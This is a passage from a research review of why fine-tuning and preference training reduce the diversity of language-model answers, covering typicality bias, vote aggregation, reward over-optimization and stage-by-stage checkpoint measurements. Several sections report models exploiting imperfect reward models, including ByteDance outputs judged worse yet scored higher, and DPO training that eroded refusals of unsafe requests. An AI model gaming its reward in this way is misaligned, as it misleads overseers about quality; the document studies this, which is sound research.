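$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{u(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The reference model's probability now appears twice, once because of the KL penalty and once because raters reward it, and the two combine into a single exponent γ. Among equally useful answers, the trained model's probabilities are the reference model's raised to the power γ and rescaled, which is equivalent to sampling whole answers from the reference model at a temperature of 1/γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones.

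Take γ = 3, which corresponds to α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, and suppose that all four answers to the nurse's dilemma are equally useful. Cubing 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and rescaling gives

| Answer | Before | After, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Report to a supervisor | 40% | 64% |
| B. Give the colleague a day | 30% | 27% |
| C. Raise it at a meeting | 20% | 8% |
| D. Keep it private | 10% | 1% |

The effective number of answers falls from 3.6 to 2.4. No rater in this example thinks reporting the error is better than keeping it private, yet A goes from 4 times as probable as D to 64 times. The bias also means that answers raters do prefer must be preferred more strongly to overcome it. For D to end up as probable as A at β = 0.1, raters judging on usefulness alone would have to choose D about 53 percent of the time if α were zero, and about 60 percent if α were 0.2.

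It is tempting to use the fitted α of 0.57 instead. With β = 0.1 that gives γ = 6.7, and A's share would reach 87 percent. But the regression used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average, then for answers of n tokens the exponent is

$$\gamma_n = 1+\frac{\alpha}{n\beta}$$

With the same α and β, this is 1.57 for ten-token answers and 1.03 for 200-token answers. Suppose answers A and D are each 200 tokens long, have equally predictable wording, and differ only in the position they take. If A is four times as probable as D, their total log-probabilities differ by 1.39, or 0.007 per token. The fitted bias would then raise the odds of A over D from 4:1 to about 4.2:1.

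The same α has a large effect on wording. An answer that is one standard deviation more typical than another, by the measure used in HelpSteer, gains about 0.35 in reward, which at β = 0.1 multiplies its odds by about 33. If we accept the regression's estimate, typicality bias strongly favors predictable prose but barely favors the more common moral position. A rare position that needs unusual language to express would be an exception. The example with γ = 3 illustrates the mechanism and isn't an estimate of its size.

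The formula also uses one symbol for two models. The typicality term refers to the base model, while the KL penalty usually refers to the model after SFT. When the two differ, the optimum is proportional to π_SFT · π_base^(α/β), and the bias favours answers to which the base model gave high probability, even if SFT had made a different answer the most common. In that case the bias could increase diversity, although it would normally reduce it.

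### Familiar or just better?

Two answers can be equally correct and still differ in clarity, organization, tone or completeness. If clear writing is both more helpful and more predictable, the regression's estimate of the effect of typicality will include some of the effect of clarity. HelpSteer's raters also scored coherence, complexity and verbosity, so adding those scores to the regression would have been a natural way to check for this.

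Length may also be a problem. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) point out that the first few tokens of a text are hard to predict, so short texts look atypical simply because of their length. The one-word story "Silence" scored as extremely surprising until they put the writing prompt before it. Zhang and colleagues condition on the prompt, which helps, but their regression has no term for length. If raters prefer longer answers, part of α may reflect that preference.

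Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried to make pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality, and failed. Raising one model's sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made its stories much less predictable. They then scored four pairs for coherence without knowing which story was which. The ordinary stories, sampled at 1.0, all scored 5 out of 5, while the others scored 2, 3, 4 and 4. In one of the less predictable stories, a river is missing from a map that had just shown it. Next they paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, and two of the four less predictable ones scored 1 and 2. Across both sets, they preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs. Eight pairs and two raters are too few to settle much, but the results show how a reader with no particular preference for familiar text could produce a positive α.

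One could avoid these confounds by training one model on the original preferences and another on preferences with the typicality term removed, then comparing the variety of their answers. Zhang and colleagues didn't do this, and they leave the correction of biased reward models to future work. No later study seems to have done it either. The closest is *BiasReducer* (2026), which edits biases out of existing reward models and then trains two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, with an original reward model and with its edited version. One variant of the method improved accuracy on three bias-focused benchmarks by 6 to 16 percentage points, averaged over five reward models. A future study could use this method to remove typicality bias and compare the diversity of language models trained with the original and edited reward models.

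Models that developers have already trained provide some indirect evidence. If raters' taste for typical text were a strong influence, preference optimization should make a model's writing more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini generated short stories with two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of training, and measured the stories' surprisal per token under a base model from the other family. After SFT, surprisal was 9.2 percent lower for OLMo-2 and 24.9 percent lower for Zephyr than for stories from each family's own base model. After DPO, the reductions were 7.0 and 24.0 percent, so DPO did not make the stories more predictable and may have made them slightly less so. Zephyr's DPO data came from UltraFeedback, one of the datasets in which Zhang and colleagues found that preferred answers were more probable. Predictability isn't the same as variety, and the stories came from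 only ten prompts, but the result is hard to reconcile with a large typicality effect at the preference stage, at least for these two families.

### Familiarity that raters didn't supply

A reward model can favour familiar text even if the raters don't, because developers usually build it from a pretrained language model and it may keep some of that model's biases. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models by having each score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" More frequent tokens scored higher than they should have, even after the researchers controlled for how positive the words were. The researchers compare this to the mere-exposure effect, but also suggest that the preference may come from the underlying language models. Word frequency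 is a cruder measure than probability given a prompt, so the finding is related to typicality bias but doesn't confirm it.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) provides evidence of such leakage by comparing reward models built on Llama with others built on Gemma. The two groups differ in how they weigh agency against communion, two broad dimensions psychologists use to classify values. More preference data narrowed the gap, but in one set of reward models a striking difference remained after more than 630,000 preferences. If typicality bias works the same way, replacing the raters would not remove all of it.

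### Disagreement averaged into one score

Raters may also disagree because they hold different values. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* lists this separately from typicality bias and notes that neither problem goes away with more preference data. According to that paper, fitting one reward to raters with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others across all voters.

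A Borda count can favour an answer that few people think is best. Suppose 45 raters rank the nurse's options A, B, D because safety matters most to them. Another 45 put loyalty first and rank them D, B, A, and the last 10 rank them B, A, D. Option B, giving the colleague a day to come forward, beats each of A and D in 55 of 100 comparisons, and A beats D by the same margin. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons puts B about 0.13 above A, and A about 0.13 above D. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives all three the same probability, the optimum is 75 percent B, 20 percent A and 5 percent D, even though only 10 of the 100 raters ranked B first.

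Nobody in this example favours familiar text, yet the trained model is still narrow, so removing typicality bias from the ratings would not change the result. To tell the two causes apart, researchers need many ratings of the same answers, ideally with some answers reworded to change their predictability but not the position they take. Most preference datasets, however, have only a few ratings per item.

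Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings of each of 750 answers to 50 open-ended prompts, and 25 judgments of each of 500 pairs of answers. Raters often disagreed, sometimes dividing almost evenly among the options. They then compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four AI judges (language models prompted to grade answers). All three kinds of score tracked the human averages less well when the answers were of similar quality or the raters disagreed. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally, which would lead training to favour one of them.

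The falling correlations are weaker evidence for this than they appear. An error of half a point in a model's scores barely changes the ranking if average ratings range from 2 to 5, but it can reorder most of the answers if the ratings all lie between 3.4 and 3.6. Correlations would therefore drop among similar answers even if the reward models were just as accurate on them. They would also drop where raters disagree, because the average rating is then a noisier target. Schaeffer and colleagues criticize three of the paper's other claims but do not address this one.

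The concern about training doesn't depend on the correlations. A reward model with errors of ordinary size will score equally good answers differently, and a small β magnifies even small differences between those scores.

The same data bear on typicality, because the language models' scores were based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. If people use familiarity to choose between answers of similar quality, they should rate the more probable ones higher, but perplexity tracked the human ratings less well for these answers. This isn't a fair test, though, because Jiang and colleagues selected the similar answers by their human ratings, which removes most of the rating differences that familiarity could have caused.

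### When AI does the labelling

Developers increasingly use AI judges in place of human raters, so it matters whether the judges have the same bias. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared model and human verdicts on pairs from Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 dialogues in which people chose between two chatbots' answers. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity and found that four of six open models favoured the less surprising answer more strongly than people did. Those four models did so to a similar degree whether or not they had written the answer themselves. The study could not compute perplexity for GPT-4, but *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) used GPT-3 to measure it instead. The summaries that GPT-4 rated highest had lower perplexity than those that experts rated highest. GPT-4's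 ratings also varied with the perplexity of the document being summarized, while the experts' ratings did not.

Wataoka and colleagues also suggest that judges overrate their own answers because those answers are familiar, but later work makes this doubtful. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still finds self-preference on a coding test when comparing only the lowest-perplexity outputs. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes an average of 89.6 percent of measured self-preference to judges being unsure on hard questions, where they are also likely to favour other models' wrong answers. Neither result contradicts the finding that judges favour predictable text in general.

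That finding doesn't hold for every judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini had the model from each training stage of OLMo-2 and Zephyr choose the better story in 200 pairs, with length held fixed. The OLMo-2 judges were 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to choose a story for every drop of 1 in its average surprise per token, while the Zephyr judges slightly preferred less predictable stories. The human raters in the HelpSteer regression were about 14 points more likely to choose an answer for the same drop, although they were rating very different texts. Training hardly changed the judges' preference for predictable stories, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than about 5 points even for the pairs that differed most. Every pair combined stories from different training stages, so the study could not separate a preference for predictable writing from a preference for the style of a later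 stage. On this evidence, switching from human to AI labels could strengthen or weaken typicality bias, depending on the judge and the kind of text.

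## Experiments on over-optimizing the reward

Over-optimization occurs when training keeps raising the score on an imperfect reward while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls. It could reduce variety by pushing the model towards the few kinds of text that the reward overrates. Testing this requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the reward model, and collecting new human judgments at every stage of training is expensive.

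### Gold and proxy rewards

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human judgments by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of those choices. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. They treated the gold score as the true reward, so any amount by which the proxy's score exceeded it was the proxy's error.

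They optimized in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a measures how fast optimization helps at first, and b measures how fast the benefit wears off. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Beyond the peak, the proxy's score keeps rising while the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000.

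Larger proxies and more preference data both raised the gold score. A KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting model, much as stopping early would, but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from that model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

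$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of M, and exceeding it risks over-optimization. Experiments on the dependence on M used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold score and log M explained 99.0 percent, so the exact shape is uncertain. A straight line in M explained only 57 percent. These experiments used best-of-n and reweighted samples, and training a language model against the proxies was left to future work.

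None of these curves shows variety, and KL divergence from the starting model is a poor substitute for measuring it. Suppose training reversed the base model's probabilities in the nurse example, from 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent to 10, 20, 30 and 40. The KL divergence would be 0.46, but the effective number of answers would stay at 3.6. The earlier shift to 90, 6, 3 and 1 percent has a similar divergence, 0.55, but it cut the effective number of answers to 1.5.

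### Over-optimization without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the quality of its outputs shows the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained open Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL penalty, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence for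 the rise and fall than for Gao's formula.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how weakly the preference pairs constrain the model. Suppose one rater prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody compares either with C. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is minimized whenever the trained model also gives them equal probability, whether they get nearly 50 percent each or C gets almost all of it. The data therefore don't prevent a collapse onto an answer that no rater has seen. In a small simulation with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

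Pairs with only one rating can narrow a model's outputs more directly. If the one rater chose A over B, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between them widens, whatever the value of β. The wider population might split 60/40, but the data show only that A was preferred. IPO instead uses a squared loss that is lowest at a fixed gap. In the experiments, it stayed closer to the reference model and seemed less prone to over-optimization, as one would expect if the unlimited gap were part of the problem.

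In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) study likelihood displacement, in which even the preferred answers lose probability during training with DPO and similar methods. They trained models with DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten prompts. Much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose. In a more realistic test, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals of unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 percent.

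Razin and colleagues find that displacement is worst when the model represents the preferred and rejected answers similarly. The update follows the difference between the two representations, so the features they share largely cancel, and what remains may favour an answer unrelated to either. Removing the most similar pairs from the data prevented the loss of refusals.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, describe the same effect as a competition between two forces. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, and let c_w and c_l be the weights that the loss gives to raising the first and lowering the second. In an idealized process with infinitely small steps,

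$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y_w)=c_w\|g_w\|^2-c_l\,(g_w\cdot g_l)$$

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y_l)=c_w\,(g_w\cdot g_l)-c_l\|g_l\|^2$$

DPO always makes the two weights equal. Suppose that g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, so g_w · g_l = 1.6. With both weights at 1, the chosen answer's log-probability changes at a rate of 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and the rejected answer's at 1.6 − 4 = −2.4. Both log-probabilities fall, but the gap between them grows. If the loss weighted the chosen answer between 1.6 and 2.5 times as heavily as the rejected one, the chosen answer would become more likely and the rejected one less likely. Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band, and their method, reward calibration, rescales the two parts of the gradient to move training into it.

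Preventing displacement, in which the chosen answer loses probability during training, doesn't necessarily preserve diversity. If most raters prefer reporting a nurse's error to keeping it private, a model that preserves the first answer and suppresses the second loses the minority's view. Displacement can sometimes increase diversity, because the probability that the chosen answer loses may spread over many alternatives.

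### Variety before and after the peak

In PPO training at ByteDance, a model's responses lost some of their variety while their overall quality was still rising. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that test scores peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined, while the entropy of the responses fell continuously. If over-optimization caused most of the narrowing, variety should have held up until quality began to decline.

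The comparison has two weaknesses. The overall score combines many skills, so it may obscure tasks on which the model began to exploit the reward well before step 3,500. Entropy also falls when a model stops making mistakes, so part of the early decline may be harmless.

With direct methods, entropy can rise before it falls. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained two of Cohere's Command R models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC's, and tracked the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens. Under DPO and IPO, this entropy rose early in training, while the preferred answers became less likely and the win rate improved, then began to fall at about the same point as the win rate. For these two methods, the later narrowing does coincide with over-optimization, at least at the level of single tokens.

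The hinge loss produced the opposite pattern. Entropy among the top ten tokens kept rising while their combined probability fell, so the model became more likely to pick tokens outside the ten. Shi and colleagues link this to more random output and to models switching languages mid-answer. A model can therefore be over-optimized even as its token probabilities become less concentrated. Even under DPO and IPO, the variety of word sequences across different prompts kept increasing after performance began to decline, which the researchers attribute to irrelevant or nonsensical tokens.

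That kind of variety isn't useful, and the measurements don't establish how useful variety changed. Shi and colleagues estimate per-input diversity from token entropy instead of sampling many answers to each prompt. Token entropy can be high because the wording varies, even if every answer gives the same advice. Their models had also been instruction-tuned before the experiment, so the results provide little evidence about how far the models ended up from a base model. A reward model computed the win rates, so the quality measure is also a proxy.

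### Would a better reward model help?

Shen and colleagues used rewards of different reliability in the same training process. Verifiers checked some answers directly, for example by running code. On other tasks with known solutions, a generative reward model compared the answer with the correct one. The remaining tasks, such as creative writing and role-play, had no ground truth, so the generative reward model compared the answer with the best of several that the model had produced after SFT. Test scores improved throughout training on the tasks checked by verifiers, until about step 2,800 on the tasks where the reward model had the correct answer, and only until about step 2,100 on the tasks where it did not.

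If exploitation of the reward were the main cause of low variety, entropy should be lowest on tasks without ground truth, but it was notably higher there than on maths, coding and logic. This doesn't rule out over-optimization, because a poem can be good in many ways while a sum has one right answer, so entropy would differ between such tasks under any reward.

About 90 percent of newly collected prompts received scores suggesting that the model had beaten the reference answer, but the team read the outputs and found that many were worse than the reference and exploited the reward. The team then trained a model on the original data and the 10 percent of new prompts with the lowest scores, putting coding and maths first. On tasks without ground truth, this model kept higher entropy than one trained in the ordinary way, but on the other tasks its entropy was lower.

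The first of those results would be expected if reward exploitation causes narrowing. But a model that trains on code and maths first also gets less early practice on creative tasks, and models generally change less on tasks they have trained on less. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to keep the prompts and the amount of training fixed and vary only the accuracy of the reward model. No published experiment seems to have done this while measuring variety.

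A more accurate reward model might lead to narrower answers, because developers can optimize against it for longer before quality drops. With invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score in the best-of-n formula peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. If a better reward model lowered b to 0.15, the peak would move to the best of about 180,000. A developer who optimized to the new peak would be choosing from a much smaller fraction of the original model's answers. If the KL divergence stayed the same, fewer errors in the reward might well leave more variety.

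The closest thing to a direct test comes from image generation. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues describe models that score well on automated rewards but converge on a single style or on overexposed pictures. They attribute this "preference mode collapse" to over-optimization along the reward model's biases. They learn a correction within the reward model's embedding space, apply it to the reward during training, and report that it maintains diversity. This intervention is better evidence that over-optimization causes collapse than a correlation would be. But the correction could also help by reducing the reward gaps between images, whether or not those gaps were errors. The result may also not extend to language models, since a chatbot that always gives the same sensible moral advice has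 no visible defect like overexposure for a correction to target.

### How much narrowing this could explain

Even an accurate reward can greatly narrow a model's outputs, so over-optimization can explain only the narrowing beyond what an accurate reward would have produced in the same training. For example, if the gold reward ranked reporting the nurse's error first, best-of-10 sampling from the base model would give that answer 99.4 percent of the time. In the training runs described earlier, a model earned the same reward for a 1 or a 2 and still settled on one of them, although it had no reward errors to exploit.

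Errors in a reward can also make a model's answers less diverse without lowering the gold score. Suppose that all four answers to the nurse's dilemma are equally good, but the proxy overrates answer B (giving the colleague a day to come forward) by 0.3. With β = 0.1, the optimum raises B's probability from 30 to 90 percent, while the gold score stays the same because the answers are equally good. This loss of diversity can begin at the first step of training, and a developer who watches for falling quality would miss it.

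The share of narrowing due to reward errors could therefore range from negligible to nearly all, depending on the prompt. It should be largest where many answers are equally good and smallest where one is clearly better. Narrowing after quality peaks is probably minor for models whose developers stopped training in time, because entropy in the ByteDance runs was already falling before the peak. Researchers could use the gold-model design to measure the share due to reward errors. They would train one language model on the gold reward and another on a proxy, with the same prompts, reward scale and β, and compare the variety of their answers. Any additional loss of variety in the second model would be due to the proxy.

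## Measurements of released models, stage by stage

To find out when a model loses diversity, researchers need a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from the end of each training stage, but few developers publish these. The timing matters because biased preference data can't explain a loss that happened before preference training.

In an early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared models after RLHF with models after SFT. In summarization, RLHF reduced both per-input and cross-input diversity on several measures of wording and meaning. In instruction following, they found no meaningful difference. Because the baseline was the SFT model, the comparison can't measure how much diversity SFT had already removed.

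*Attributing Mode Collapse in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) measured how diversity changed at each step of a typical pipeline. Karouzos and colleagues later cited it as attributing the collapse in creative tasks to the reward step, while *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) cited it as evidence that SFT alone reduces diversity. Both can be right, since a model can lose diversity at more than one step.

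Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of collapse, also measured diversity at successive training stages of Tulu-3 70B, an open model. They gave each checkpoint a direct request for poems. The semantic diversity score was 45.4 percent for the base model, 20.8 percent after SFT and 10.8 percent after DPO. SFT therefore lowered the score by 24.6 points and DPO by 10. Relative to the score before each stage, the drops were much closer, at 54 and 48 percent. By either measure, at least half of the decline came before any training on preference pairs.

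Some of the base model's diversity score may not reflect useful variety. Given a request for a poem, a base model might write one, or it might continue with a second request, a reader's comment or a page of literary criticism, and an embedding measure counts all of this as diversity. Prompting the two kinds of model alike is also hard. Tuned models normally receive requests inside a chat template, a fixed layout that marks who is speaking, which base models have not learned to use. Different prompts may account for part of the difference in scores, but using the same prompt gives at least one of the models a format that doesn't suit it.

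### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues made the most detailed comparison so far, with 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 at the 7-billion-parameter size, all descended from the same base model. Each checkpoint wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from summarization and programming to stories and contested topics. The checkpoints belong to three lines:

- Think is a reasoning model. Its SFT used about 2.3 million worked answers written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs followed, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty.
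- Instruct went through the same three stages, but its SFT examples left out the reasoning and came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models.
- RL-Zero skipped SFT and DPO. Its six models, which differ in their rewards and length of training, come from reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model.

The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

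| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The two model lines with SFT, Think and Instruct, end up with almost equally low diversity. In Think, the whole net loss of diversity occurs at SFT. In Instruct, SFT accounts for a little over half of the net loss and DPO for about a third.

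Karouzos and colleagues attribute DPO's smaller effect on Think than on Instruct to Think having already collapsed, which left little diversity to remove. But DPO also removed a smaller proportion of the remaining diversity, about 10 percent in Think and 37 percent in Instruct. They suggest that the chosen and rejected answers are both close to what a collapsed model would write anyway, which makes the gradients small. They did not report gradient measurements, and the two DPO datasets also differed. Instruct's included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. Training each line's SFT checkpoint on the other line's DPO data would help separate the effect of the model's state from that of the data.

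Human raters probably had little direct influence on either dataset. Most of the pairs came from Delta Learning, which contrasts a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's. Any human preference for familiar text, known as typicality bias, would have had to enter through the models that wrote or judged the answers. Even the 23 points that Instruct lost at DPO are therefore poor evidence for this bias in people, although they do show that preference optimization can reduce a model's diversity.

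RL-Zero kept a median of 94 percent of the base model's diversity, and at least 71 percent on every task when averaged over the six models. But its outputs were worse than those of Instruct and Think. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the RL-Zero models got 50 to 61 percent right at the first attempt, compared with 80 percent for Instruct and 93 percent for Think. An AI judge rated the RL-Zero models' stories better than the base model's only about half the time, compared with 97 percent of the time for Think's and Instruct's.

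The base model scored 56 percent on GSM8K, so the RL-Zero models may have stayed varied mainly because training changed them so little. However, one RL-Zero model, trained for longer on code, did change a great deal. On HumanEval, a programming test, it passed 66.5 percent of the time at the first attempt, up from 1.6 percent for the base model. Its overall diversity was slightly higher than the base model's, but its correct programs were more alike than the base model's few correct ones.

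### Questions about values and truth

The averages hide large differences between tasks. Karouzos and colleagues treat two of the tasks as tests of value pluralism: PRISM, a collection of prompts from a multicultural group of participants, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. The scores below measure semantic diversity.

| Task and line | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
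|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Think | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.089 | 0.091 |
| PRISM, Instruct | 0.408 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| TruthfulQA, Think | 0.353 | 0.119 | 0.074 | 0.075 |
| TruthfulQA, Instruct | 0.353 | 0.327 | 0.158 | 0.115 |

On PRISM, both lines finish with 78 percent less diversity than the base model, and SFT accounts for 97 percent of the loss in Think and 84 percent in Instruct. On TruthfulQA, Think again loses most at SFT, but Instruct still has 93 percent of the base model's diversity before DPO and only 45 percent after it. This is some of the study's best evidence that the preference stage can greatly reduce diversity by itself. Instruct's summaries of news articles show the same pattern. On one dataset, their diversity score falls from 0.282 to 0.083 at DPO.

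Of the two, PRISM comes closer to measuring moral variety, but the drop in diversity there doesn't show that the models abandoned particular views. The finished Think model's answers, unlike Instruct's, still contradicted one another more often than they implied one another, though perhaps only because they were incoherent. The AI judge also preferred both finished models' answers to the base model's more than 90 percent of the time, so some of the lost variety was probably poor writing.

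TruthfulQA is a doubtful test of pluralism because its questions generally have a right answer. Fewer mistakes don't explain the narrowing, though, since first-attempt accuracy slipped from 10 percent in the base model to between 8 and 9 percent in the finished ones. The share of questions that a model got right at least once in sixteen attempts also fell, from 28.5 to about 19 percent, because the models had settled more firmly on wrong answers.

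### Removed errors and real narrowing

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the diversity loss remained among correct answers on six tasks whose answers a program can check. The share was more than 83 percent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as format requirements. It was 57 to 64 percent in mathematics, 38 percent on the programming test MBPP and less than 10 percent on HumanEval.

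The IFEval result is the most worrying, because two answers can both meet a format requirement without resembling each other. The HumanEval result is less reliable, because the base model's score for correct answers comes from a small and probably easy subset of the problems. The comparison needs at least two correct answers to a problem, and the base model solved only 14 percent of the problems even once in sixteen tries.

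The exact shares also seem to depend on the averaging method. If we use the paper's average scores for the finished models and divide the diversity loss among correct answers by the total diversity loss, the share is 62 to 65 percent on MBPP instead of 38, and more than 90 percent on IFEval. On HumanEval, it stays near 10 percent for Instruct. The contrast between IFEval and HumanEval therefore holds, but the figures in between are rough.

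Narrowing among correct answers reduces the benefit of majority voting, a common way to improve accuracy by sampling many answers and taking the most frequent one. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4. Think was already right 93 percent of the time, so it had less room to improve, but its sixteen answers were also too similar for voting to correct many errors.

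### Data or method?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data affects when and how sharply diversity falls. The comparison between Think and Instruct only partly supports this, because Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. Instruct's 38 percent loss is therefore the net result of two rounds of SFT, in which the model lost 62 percent and then regained 24 percentage points.

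The second round shows that more SFT can make a collapsed model's answers more varied. The median recovery was 40 percent of the lost diversity, but it was very uneven. By the scores in the table above, Instruct's SFT restored 89 percent of the loss on TruthfulQA but only 13 percent on PRISM. On WildBench, a set of real user requests, diversity fell further.

Karouzos and colleagues think the wider range of sources likely caused the recovery. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) offer some support in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, where they report that fine-tuning on synthetic data from diverse sources can reduce the collapse of a model's output distribution. But the Instruct data also left out the reasoning and included new examples of calling software functions. A cleaner experiment would vary only the number of models that wrote the answers, keeping the base model, the prompts and the number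 of examples the same.

A loss of diversity during SFT doesn't completely rule out preference training as a cause either. The models that wrote Olmo's SFT examples had already been through post-training, which for GPT-4 included RLHF, so SFT may have passed on a teacher's low diversity, as it may have done with text-davinci-002. Measurements of Olmo's checkpoints can show at which stage Olmo lost diversity, but not how its teachers lost theirs.

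### How supervised fine-tuning narrows answers

The effect of the examples follows from the SFT loss. Let p(y) be the model's probability for answer y and q(y) the share of the examples that give it. Treating the four answers in the nurse dilemma as single outcomes, the gradient of the average loss with respect to the score z(y) that the model assigns to an answer is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}}{\partial z(y)}=p(y)-q(y)$$

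Training lowers the score of answers the model gives more often than the examples do, and raises the score of answers it gives less often. If the examples split 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, as the base model's answers do, nothing changes on average. If every example recommends reporting the error to a supervisor, the other three answers keep losing probability as long as training continues, even though nobody has judged them worse.

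Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, distinguish two ways that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can reduce diversity. A model may fit the common patterns in its examples and neglect the rare ones, or it may forget variety from pretraining that the examples don't contain. In the nurse case, a model could neglect the recommendation of privacy if 5 percent of the answers in the dataset included it, and could forget it if none did. They tested nine models, and included three that had only been pretrained because earlier alignment could obscure the effect of SFT. They report that answers became less varied after SFT.

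Their main dataset for instructions was Alpaca, whose answers all came from one OpenAI model. The result therefore shows that ordinary SFT on a popular dataset narrows a model, but it doesn't show that SFT must. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests that stronger claim with collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. For a distribution p, it is

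$$C(p)=\sum_y p(y)^2$$

The ratio R = C(model)/C(target) is above 1 when the model is too narrow and below 1 when it is too varied. In the nurse example, the collision probability C rises from 0.30 in the base model to 0.81 after the shift to 90, 6, 3 and 1 percent. With the base model as the target, R is about 2.7.

If one repeated the fine-tuning many times on fresh samples of data, the average ratio would be

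$$\mathbb{E}[R]=1+\frac{\text{variance}+\|b\|^2+2\,p\cdot b}{C(p)}$$

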